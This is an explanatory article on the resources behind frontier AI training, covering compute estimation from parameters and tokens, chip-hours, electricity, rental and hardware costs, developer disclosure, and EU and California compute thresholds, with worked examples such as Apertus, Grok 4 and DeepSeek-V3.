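# What it takes to train a frontier AI model: computation, money, electricity, unlabelled data and human work

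## What goes into making a large model and how it is measured

A large AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training on a very large body of data, mostly text, instead of from rules that programmers write. The chatbot ChatGPT runs on such models. Making one takes specialised chips working for weeks or months, the electricity to run them, a lot of money, and people who gather data, write examples and judge answers. Engineers measure the computation in arithmetic operations and the electricity in kilowatt-hours. Human work is harder to measure, because the result can depend on whether one counts hours, people, wages or examples written.

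### Parameters, tokens and the training step

Nearly all of today's large models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic arranged in layers. Numbers that represent the input enter the first layer. Each unit in a layer, called a "neuron" loosely after brain cells, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total on. The last layer produces a prediction.

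Those strengths, along with a few other adjustable numbers, are the network's parameters (many writers call them weights). A large model has billions of them. They begin as random values, and training sets them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, gives the example of a network that processes images. Its early layers may come to detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Edge detectors develop during training, without a programmer writing them, because they help the network's predictions.

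A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word such as "house" is usually a single token, while a rare one such as "photolithography" is split into several. As a rule of thumb, 100 tokens of English are about 75 words. Because models process text as tokens, developers measure text datasets in tokens too, and the largest contain trillions.

In one training step, the network makes predictions on a batch of examples, and the training program measures how wrong they were, then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The average error is called the loss. For example, suppose a model has a single parameter *w*, currently 2, and predicts the price of a bag of apples in dollars by multiplying the number of apples by *w*. A bag of 3 apples actually costs $9.

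1. The model predicts 2 × 3 = 6 dollars, which is 3 too low. If the measure of error is the square of the difference, the loss is 9.
2. Calculus gives the slope of the loss at this point: 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. The minus sign means that raising *w* would lower the loss.
3. The program moves *w* by a small fraction of the slope, say 0.01 × 18 = 0.18, to 2.18. The prediction is now $6.54 and the loss has dropped to about 6.05.

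After enough repetitions, *w* settles at 3. Training takes small steps instead of jumping straight to 3 because real data contain many examples that favour different values, and a value that fits one exactly may fit the rest badly. Small steps let the parameters settle on a compromise. A large language model is trained in the same way, with billions of parameters and, typically, millions of tokens in each step.

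### From raw data to a usable system

Developers first gather data such as text and images from the internet and elsewhere. They then remove duplicates, filter out harmful or private content and put the rest into a standard format. Bengio and colleagues note that this can take a lot of labour.

Pretraining comes next. It is the first and usually the longest stage of training. The model learns to predict all of that data, which for text means predicting each token from the ones before it. According to Bengio and colleagues, pretraining a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. An accelerator is a chip built for neural-network arithmetic, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's tensor processing unit (TPU).

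Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues the text it is given. It will continue the opening of a news story in the same style. If given a question, it may answer or it may produce more questions, since questions on web pages often appear in lists. A base model contains a great deal of information about the world, but it does not reliably follow instructions, stay in the role of an assistant or refuse dangerous requests.

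Post-training is all the later training that makes a base model usable. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as well-written answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks and the training program adjusts it according to a score. The score may come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Bengio and colleagues rate post-training as needing moderate compute and a lot of labour, though synthetic data (training data that a model has written or rewritten) is reducing the labour. Building the finished model into a product, with a chat window, filters and web access, is a separate job.

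How much each stage contributes to a model's ability is debatable. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base model with the post-trained one on the multiple-choice questions from a set of professional and academic exams. The base model did as well on average, and OpenAI concluded that the exam abilities came mainly from pretraining. Post-training improved factual accuracy and adherence to the behaviour the company wanted. Multiple-choice questions suit a base model, though, because it only has to pick a letter, so its weakness at holding a conversation doesn't lower its score.

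Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, took a similar view in November 2026. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki describes a developer who builds a large computer, uses it to pretrain a model on a large unstructured dataset, and then draws out the model's latent abilities by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Pachocki calls this a simplification and accepts that newer methods can blur the boundary between the stages. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, write that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Both accounts can be true, since later training can achieve more with a better base model. But counting only pretraining would understate what it took to make a recent model.

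### Learning with labels and without them

The stages also differ in where the right answers come from. A label is an answer that a person or another outside source attaches to a training example. A collection of film reviews can illustrate the main ways of learning with and without labels.

Supervised learning works well, but people have to label every training example. For example, someone reads each review and marks it "positive" or "negative", and the model learns to predict the label. It can then sort reviews that nobody has read.

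In unsupervised learning, the data have no labels and the program looks for structure in them. It might group film reviews by the words they share, without a list of genres or names for the groups. A person looking over the groups might then notice that one holds mostly reviews of horror films and another mostly reviews of musicals.

In self-supervised learning, the program takes the answer from the data itself. For example, it hides the last word of the review "The ending made me cry", has the model predict it, and compares the prediction with "cry". This gives a right answer and a measurable error at every step without anyone having to annotate the review.

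Pretraining on text is self-supervised in this sense, though writers often call it unsupervised too. "Unsupervised" is the older and broader term, and it means that no one labelled the data. "Self-supervised" is more specific because it also indicates where the answers come from. It is the clearer term in practice, because the training step looks just like the supervised one, in which the model makes a prediction, the prediction is compared with the answer, and the model is adjusted. Every token of the text is an answer to check predictions against, which readers may not realise if they hear only "unsupervised". Whichever term is used, people still had a part in producing the data, because they wrote the reviews.

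Reinforcement learning does not fit any of these descriptions neatly. The model gets a score for what it did, often without anyone having written down a correct answer.

### Operations, dollars, kilowatt-hours and people

The basic unit of computation is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, and it depends mainly on how many parameters the model has and how many tokens it trains on. The totals are so large that engineers write them as powers of ten. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported 6 × 10^23 FLOP (a 6 followed by 23 zeros) in 2024, along with 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Both figures appear in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a yearly scoring of how much AI companies disclose.

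The word "compute" can mean an amount of calculation, the speed at which a chip calculates (FLOP per second), or the chips themselves. The first two differ in the same way as the distance a car travels and its speed.

Electricity has the same trap. Power is the rate at which a device draws electricity at a given moment, in watts. Energy is what it uses over a period, in watt-hours or, for larger amounts, kilowatt-hours (kWh). The connection is simple:

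energy = power × time

A 40-watt light bulb left on for five hours uses 200 watt-hours, or 0.2 kWh, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Measuring electricity*. A 1,500-watt hair dryer uses 1 kWh in 40 minutes, according to *kilowatthour examples* from the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec, and a 10-watt device takes 100 hours to use the same amount. The hair dryer draws 150 times as much power, but both add the same amount to the bill. AI21's training run used as much electricity as one such hair dryer running continuously for 43 to 58 years.

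News about AI usually gives figures for power, because power determines how large a grid connection a data centre needs. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* put the capacity of all AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. (A gigawatt is a million kilowatts.) A figure in gigawatts is not enough to work out how much electricity a particular model took, because it leaves out the time. A data centre that draws a steady 100 megawatts, or 100,000 kilowatts, for 90 days uses 216 million kWh, the same as one that draws 200 megawatts for 45 days.

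The computation used in a training run can be converted into cost and energy through chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one accelerator in use for one hour. Multiplying the number of chip-hours by the price per chip-hour gives the cost, and multiplying it by the power draw per chip gives the energy. These estimates usually cover only the final training run, which produced the released model, and exclude the experiments before it, so they can leave out most of the money spent. IBM told Wan and colleagues that its small Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, of which $2 million went to the final pretraining run.

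The amount of human work cannot be calculated from chip-hours. A training run can double in size without any extra labelling, and a week of specialists writing difficult problems may add very little to the computation. Human work includes writing the original text, cleaning and labelling data, rating a model's answers, and engineering. These need to be considered separately because a claim that is true of labelling may be false of writing.

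### What "frontier" means, and why its developers publish so little

A frontier model is one that was among the most capable in the world when it appeared. Such models also tend to be among those trained with the most compute. The term needs a date because newer models overtake older ones. GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

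Precise figures for these models have become scarce. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a long research paper. Three years later, it withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute and dataset construction from its report on the model, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) reports that the documentation for later models is scattered across system cards, launch posts and product pages.

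Other companies are no more forthcoming. Wan and colleagues scored 13 developers on 100 items of disclosure and found that the average had dropped from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because they had made the test harder by replacing more than half of the items and tightening others. Only IBM and the business software company Writer disclosed the compute, energy and water used in their final training runs. AI21 Labs had published its FLOP and kilowatt-hours a year earlier but no longer did. Anthropic and OpenAI scored no points on the nine compute items. The developers whose models probably used the most compute, according to outside estimates, disclosed the least.

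Wan and colleagues suggest that companies see their spending on compute as a competitive edge, and that copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their data. They also note that IBM earned every available point for data, compute and cost, which in their view makes secrecy largely a choice. This is partly right, but the details of a $10 million model would be of little use to a rival, so IBM's openness is weak evidence of how much disclosure would harm a company at the frontier.

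When OpenAI published the loss of its base models in November 2026, Pachocki wrote that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, but that the need for shared safety measures mattered more. On OpenAI's test data, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has fallen below 0.8 with later models. No other laboratory's figures were available, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, and they might not be comparable anyway, since companies train on different data and divide text into tokens differently.

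Exact numbers therefore come mostly from smaller models and from companies that publicly release their models' parameters. DeepSeek, one such company in China, disclosed the size of its training data, its hardware and the length of its final training run. For most frontier models, outsiders have to estimate the computation from what is known about the chips, dates and data, and then use that estimate to work out the cost and electricity use.

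## Counting the computation in a training run

Outsiders can estimate the compute used in a training run from the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens it was trained on, or from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. When a developer publishes enough information for both estimates, outsiders can check one against the other.

### Six operations per parameter per token

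The estimate from the model is a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations that training needs for each parameter and each token. Nearly all parameters are weights, and for each weight the program does three things:

1. It makes the prediction. The program multiplies the weight by the number coming in and adds the product to the unit's total. That is 2 FLOP.
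2. It passes the error back. The program can only adjust the early layers if it knows how much their outputs contributed to the error. It works backward from the last layer, multiplying each unit's share of the error by the weight and adding the product to a total for the layer before. That is another 2 FLOP.
3. It finds the slope for the weight itself. The program multiplies the same share of the error by the number that came in during the prediction, and adds the product to a sum over all the tokens in the batch. That makes 2 more.

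Engineers call the prediction the forward pass and the rest the backward pass, which takes twice as much computation. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and so a million weights, each token takes 2 million FLOP forward and 4 million backward. Changing the weights afterwards takes a few more operations per weight, but this happens only once per step. Since a step covers millions of tokens, it adds almost nothing to the total.

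The formula leaves out attention, the part of a language model that compares each token with others in the text. Attention multiplies numbers computed from the text by each other instead of by parameters, and the computation it requires per token grows with the length of the text.

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. One version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The team instead used a script that adds up each kind of operation, for texts 4,096 tokens long, and got 6.74 × 10^24, which is 7% more. Attention explains nearly all of the gap. By the script's formulas, attention takes about 11 billion FLOP per token in the forward pass, compared with about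 140 billion for the parameters. With texts of 65,536 tokens, the longest that Apertus can handle, attention would take 16 times as much, which is more than the parameters take. The team used such long texts only in a separate phase of training, so the formula works well for the run as a whole.

### Mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning

Apertus is a dense model, which means that every token passes through all of its parameters. Many recent large models are mixtures of experts instead. Their layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks only a few of them to process each token. For these models, the formula therefore uses the number of active parameters, meaning the ones that process any single token.

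Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total number of parameters instead would give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 20 times too high. This mistake is easy to make because headlines often give the total. The total still matters for memory, since the chips have to store every expert.

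Estimates for reinforcement learning can be too low, because the factor of 6 covers only training on text that already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write its attempts first. Writing each token takes a forward pass, or 2 FLOP per active parameter. For example, a model with 100 billion active parameters might write 4 trillion tokens, of which the developer uses 1 trillion for training. The writing takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP and the training 6 × 10^23, so an estimate that left out the writing would miss more than half of the computation.

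### Counting from the chips

The other estimate also takes one line:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

A chip's peak speed is the speed it would reach if its arithmetic units were never idle. Utilisation is the share of that speed that training achieves. It is well below 100% because chips sit idle while numbers arrive from memory or from other chips, and because hardware fails. Utilisation tends to be especially low when the model generates text during reinforcement learning, because it produces tokens one after another and the chip spends much of its time fetching parameters. This stage can therefore take up a larger share of the chip-hours than of the FLOP.

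Nvidia's H100, a GPU that many developers used from 2023 on, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. Nvidia also advertises a speed of 1,979 trillion for "sparse" arithmetic, in which the chip skips weights that are zero. This requires half of the weights to be zero in a fixed pattern. Ordinary training has no such pattern, so the lower figure is the right one for estimating compute, and using the sparse figure doubles the estimate.

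The H100's peak speed is twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, but a developer may not get the full speedup. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tried 8-bit arithmetic partway through training the smaller Apertus model, which has 8 billion parameters. They report that training became 26% faster, but that the loss rose noticeably after about 300 billion tokens, so they went back to 16-bit.

For the larger model, the main run took around 6 million GPU-hours on Nvidia GH200 modules, whose GPU has about the same peak speed as an H100. An outsider who knew only this, and assumed 35% utilisation, would calculate:

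6,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × (989 × 10^12) × 0.35 ≈ 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 11% above the script's count and 19% above the short formula. For an estimate with a guessed utilisation, this is good agreement.

The actual utilisation follows from the training speed. With 4,096 GPUs, each processed 723 tokens per second. At about 450 billion FLOP per token, that is 325 trillion FLOP per second, or 33% of the peak. At this speed, 15 trillion tokens take 5.8 million GPU-hours, close to the reported 6 million. Part of the loss comes from spreading the work across so many GPUs. With the same batch of text, each GPU in the group of 4,096 was 80% as efficient as one in a group of 32.

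However, Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe the 6 million GPU-hours as an underestimate, since it excludes failures, downtime and early performance problems. They think a realistic time for the whole run is about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. Utilisation over all those hours is only 21%. Both 33% and 21% are correct figures for the same model, but the lower one is the better guide to a budget because idle chips cost money too.

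### A reference run of 10^26 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP is a convenient reference for working out costs and electricity use. It takes about 15 times as much computation as the Apertus run. A model with 500 billion active parameters would reach 10^26 FLOP after training on about 33 trillion tokens.

At 35% utilisation, an H100 does 989 trillion × 0.35 ≈ 346 trillion FLOP per second. The reference run then takes:

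10^26 ÷ (3.46 × 10^14) ≈ 2.9 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 80 million chip-hours

With 100,000 H100s this would take about 33 days. The result depends heavily on utilisation, since the run needs 94 million chip-hours at 30% and 70 million at 40%.

Newer chips need fewer hours for the same run. Nvidia's B200, which came into wide use in 2025, has a peak of about 2,250 trillion FLOP per second in the same 16-bit format. At 35% utilisation, the reference run takes about 35 million chip-hours on B200s. The savings in money and electricity are proportionally smaller than the saving in hours, because each hour on a B200 costs more and uses more electricity.

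### The largest known runs

The research institute Epoch AI keeps a database of training compute. The table shows some of its figures, with the time each run would take on H100s at 35% utilisation. (The older models trained on other chips.)

| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Equivalent H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 14 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 250,000 |
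| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 17 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 30 million |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 280 million |

The figure for GPT-3 is more reliable than the one for GPT-4, which is an outside estimate. Anyone can repeat the GPT-3 calculation from OpenAI's paper.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. The figures in the table roughly match this estimate. Compute grew 68-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or about 4.5-fold a year, and 17-fold from GPT-4 to Grok 3, or about 4.3-fold a year.

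The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year, one of about 5 × 10^27 FLOP would be expected by December 2026. Companies may have carried out runs that large without announcing them, so the lack of a known example is weak evidence that growth has slowed.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

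On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded to OpenAI's publication of its loss figures by publishing the equivalent curve for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many of them much less.

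Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote the same day that people generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. He added, according to IT之家, that the models under 10^26 operations include some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Each of these models therefore took less computation than the reference run, and less than a fifth of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, which came out the year before.

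The figure reportedly includes post-training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, cites a clarification from McCandlish. This matters because a model could use little computation in pretraining and then a great deal in reinforcement learning.

But "most of the models released" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, suggests that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could have used more than 10^26, and probably Claude Opus 5.5 as well. This is a guess, but Mythos and Fable are the company's most capable lines. The statement also does not cover unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts include three of these, from August, September and November 2026.

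It is also unclear how Anthropic counts the computation for a model that builds on an earlier one. A developer can continue training an existing model instead of starting again, or train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Nesov suspects Anthropic does both. If the company counts only the new training, the total computation behind such a model could be well above the stated figure.

Even so, the disclosure is a useful test of outside estimates. Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models initially took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, in 8-bit arithmetic. The new guess is about 450 billion active parameters and 27 trillion tokens (60 per parameter), which by the formula gives 6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter of the earlier figure. An error of that size in the FLOP count would make any cost or electricity estimate based on it wrong by the same factor.

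Epoch's trend describes the largest runs, so smaller runs at Anthropic do not contradict it, but they make compute a worse guide to what a model can do. IT之家 reports that McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not get much larger. Anthropic benefits from looking efficient, but McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure would help competitors, and the company has supported a stricter legal threshold that could affect it more than most competitors.

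### Compute thresholds in law

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The European count also includes the computation used to generate synthetic data.

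On H100s at 35% utilisation, it would take 8 million chip-hours to reach the European threshold and 80 million to reach the Californian one. If Epoch's estimate is right, GPT-4's training compute was above the European threshold and far below the Californian one. Apertus, a publicly funded academic project, used about two-thirds of the compute needed to reach the European threshold.

Compute appeals to legislators because a developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. But a compute threshold only works if models trained with more compute are more capable. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that laws on frontier AI largely assume that more pretraining is the path to more capable models. He saw growing evidence that pretraining was reaching its limits and that companies were turning to other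 methods, such as letting models reason for longer when they answer. Pretraining has kept improving since then, as OpenAI's loss figures show, but the worry about thresholds looks justified, since some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier stayed below 10^26 FLOP.

Those models fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model if Anthropic's count matches the legal one. The law would still apply to the company if any of its other models crossed the threshold. The European rules are more likely to cover them, because the threshold is ten times lower and the Commission can designate a model below it.

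Anthropic called the threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, IT之家 reports. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. A lower threshold would cover more of the capable models, but it would also cover models no better than the outdated GPT-4, and it would need lowering again if training kept getting more efficient.

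International agreements face a similar problem. Some proposals would limit dangerous AI by monitoring large groups of chips, and backslashN calls the disclosure "really bad news" for them because smaller, unmonitored groups might be enough. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If a model at the level of Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and new methods have since cut the requirement to a third, an equally capable model would still take 10^26 FLOP. That would occupy 100,000 H100s for about a month, which would be hard to hide.

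## Working out what a training run costs in dollars

The cost of a training run depends on whether the developer rents its chips or owns them. For an owner, an estimate can count the full price of the hardware or only the value it lost during training. For a single run, the highest of these estimates can be about thirty times the lowest.

### Renting, owning and buying

The rental cost of a training run is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the hourly price, which is what a company without its own chips would pay. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) point out in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* that the hourly price already includes electricity and networking. Adding an electricity bill to the rent therefore counts the electricity twice.

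A developer that owns its chips pays no rent, but the chips lose value as better ones come out. The owned-hardware cost of a run is the value the chips lose during it plus the cost of electricity. This measures what the run cost the company if the chips will be used for other work afterwards.

Cottier and colleagues' full study, *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), assumes that a chip's value falls by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, because the amount of computation a dollar buys has been growing at that rate. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so after a year the chip is worth 10^−0.14, or 72%, of its price. Over a short run, the loss is close to 0.14 × ln 10 ≈ 0.32 of the value per year:

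hardware cost ≈ value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Suppose a new H100, including its share of the server and the network, is worth $40,000. A year has 8,760 hours, so the reference run's 80 million chip-hours are about 9,130 chip-years, and the hardware cost is 9,130 × $40,000 × 0.32 ≈ $117 million. Electricity might add $8 million to $20 million.

The purchase cost is the full price of all the chips, which is the money a company needs before it can start. For 100,000 H100s at $40,000 each, it is $4 billion. It depends on how quickly the company wants to finish. With 25,000 chips, the reference run would take 133 days instead of 33, and the hardware would cost $1 billion. The owned-hardware cost would stay the same because the run would use the same number of chip-hours. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimate a purchase cost of $800 million and an owned-hardware cost of $40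 million.

According to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, some companies argue that chips have a long useful life, while others consider about three years the most accurate estimate. If a chip loses the same amount of value every year, the reference run's hardware cost is $122 million with a three-year life and $61 million with a six-year one.

Rents in 2026 support the longer estimate. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found every GPU model it tracked renting for 9% to 143% more than steady depreciation over six years would imply. But high rents also mean that an owner who trains a model gives up more income from renting the chips out. The run looks cheap in the accounts, which leave out this lost income.

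### The reference run at 2026 prices

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, use a range of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour for chips with the H100's peak speed. For the reference run, this gives:

80 million × $1.50 = $120 million

80 million × $3.00 = $240 million

Prices have moved towards the top of this range. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 in mid-October 2026. The reference run would have cost $136 million at $1.70 an hour and $219 million at $2.74. The two measures differ slightly, but the run clearly became much more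 expensive within a year.

Advertised prices are higher still. EconoTimes gives a median of $3.53 for the same week in October. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its list price for an H100 to $4.50 that month. The reference run would cost $360 million at that price. A large developer would probably pay less. SemiAnalysis says that companies rent most GPUs under privately negotiated contracts of at least six months, and that AI laboratories often sign for four or five years.

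Newer chips lower the cost of a run, but by less than their speed suggests, because they rent for more. In August 2026, a B200 rented for about $5.50 to $5.80 an hour and an H100 for close to $3, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?*. The reference run needs about 35 million B200-hours, so it would cost $193 million to $203 million on B200s, compared with nearly $240 million on H100s.

The table shows what other runs would cost if each chip, an H100 or similar, rented for $1.50 or $3.00 an hour. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) collects the developers' own figures for the three smallest runs, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives the hours for Llama. Epoch AI estimated the figure for Grok 4.

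| Run | Developer | Chip-hours | Cost at $1.50 | Cost at $3.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 2.1 million | $3 million | $6 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 2.8 million | $4 million | $8 million |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss universities | 6 million | $9 million | $18 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 31 million | $46 million | $93 million |
| Reference run | – | 80 million | $120 million | $240 million |
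| Grok 4 | xAI | 246 million | $370 million | $740 million |

### What Magic's figures imply

In September 2026, Magic, a start-up building models for coding and AI research, reported the cost of two of its own training runs in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*. One run used about half as much compute as GPT-3 and cost about $0.5 million. The other was ten times as large and cost about $4 million. Magic priced both on the GB200, a recent Nvidia chip.

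Half of GPT-3's compute is about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. We can check this figure because Magic also says that the smaller run used about a fiftieth as many FLOP as DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters, according to NVIDIA, and trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to SemiAnalysis. The formula gives at least 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP for V4 Pro, and a fiftieth of that is 1.9 × 10^23.

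A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $260 million to $310 million at the smaller run's price per FLOP, and $210 million to $250 million at the larger run's. The reference run's range is $120 million to $240 million, so Magic seems to have paid more per FLOP than most of that range implies.

Most of the gap is probably because GPU rental prices have risen. In September 2026, the cheapest GB200 listed in *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, from the comparison site GPUTable, rented for $6.22 an hour. Its GPU is about as fast as a B200, so the reference run would take about 35 million hours and cost about $218 million, close to what Magic's larger run implies. The smaller run may have had lower utilisation, since a rate of 25% to 29% instead of 35% would explain its price. Rounding may also contribute, because in Magic's figures ten times the compute costs only eight times as much.

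### How Cottier and colleagues priced frontier models

Few public estimates of training costs existed before Cottier and colleagues studied 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023. Each was among the ten models that had used the most compute when it came out. The researchers also gathered 142 purchase and rental prices for 24 kinds of hardware. Google rents out its TPUs but has never sold the TPU versions in the study, so the researchers estimated their cost from likely manufacturing costs and the prices of comparable GPUs.

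"The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" found that the owned-hardware cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. On average, 44% of that cost was spent on the accelerators, 29% on the rest of the servers, 17% on the network and 9% on energy. GPT-4 was the most expensive model at $40 million, followed by Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million.

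Estimates based on rental prices instead grew 2.5-fold a year but were about twice as high on average. The researchers think rental prices overstate what developers paid, since most either owned their chips or had private agreements with cloud companies. The growth rate is therefore more reliable than the cost of any single model, though it was closer to threefold a year without the models trained on TPUs. All these figures exclude the data centre building and the cost of acquiring data.

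The twofold cost gap between renting and owning is an average over past models. For Grok 4, Epoch AI got the same median estimate from both methods, because by 2025 an H100 cost only about $2 an hour to rent. Rents have risen since then, so the gap has probably reopened.

Cottier and colleagues forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about 3.8 years before that date. If its $40 million cost is multiplied by 2.4 each year, the result is $40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion.

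### Has the billion-dollar run arrived?

xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, is the best-documented test of the forecast that training costs grow 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. The rental method assumed a price of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, and the owned-hardware method added depreciation and electricity costs. Growth at the forecast rate from GPT-4 would have given about $310 million by that date, so the estimate for Grok 4 is higher than the forecast.

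Costs then stopped rising, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive run among Epoch's estimates, in 2023 dollars. In July 2026, the record was about $400 million, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, while the forecast implied about $740 million. On this evidence, the forecast predicted such high costs somewhat too early.

But the evidence is weak, even for Grok 4. Epoch warns that its estimate draws on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. To perform Epoch's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 246 million H100-hours, the chips would have had to run at 57% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is unusually high. Using 8-bit arithmetic for part of the run could explain this. If the chips instead ran at 35% of peak speed, the run took about 400 million H100-hours and cost about $800 million at $2 an hour, or $1.1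 billion at the October 2026 price of $2.74.

Other companies' runs appear to have been cheaper, although Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that a single run would cost close to a billion dollars that year. Denain and Wu of Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in total on the final training runs of several models, including GPT-4.5, that it released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025.

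A company's total spending on compute is a poor guide to the cost of training a single model. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and this spending is growing fourfold a year. It could certainly afford a billion-dollar run, but most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, which would cost less than about $220 million on H100s at October's price.

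### DeepSeek's $5.6 million and $294,000

In January 2025, investors sold technology stocks after DeepSeek released models that it said had cost far less than those of its American rivals. The main headline was that DeepSeek-V3 had cost about $6 million to train. That number comes from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which breaks it down as follows:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
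|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Further training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

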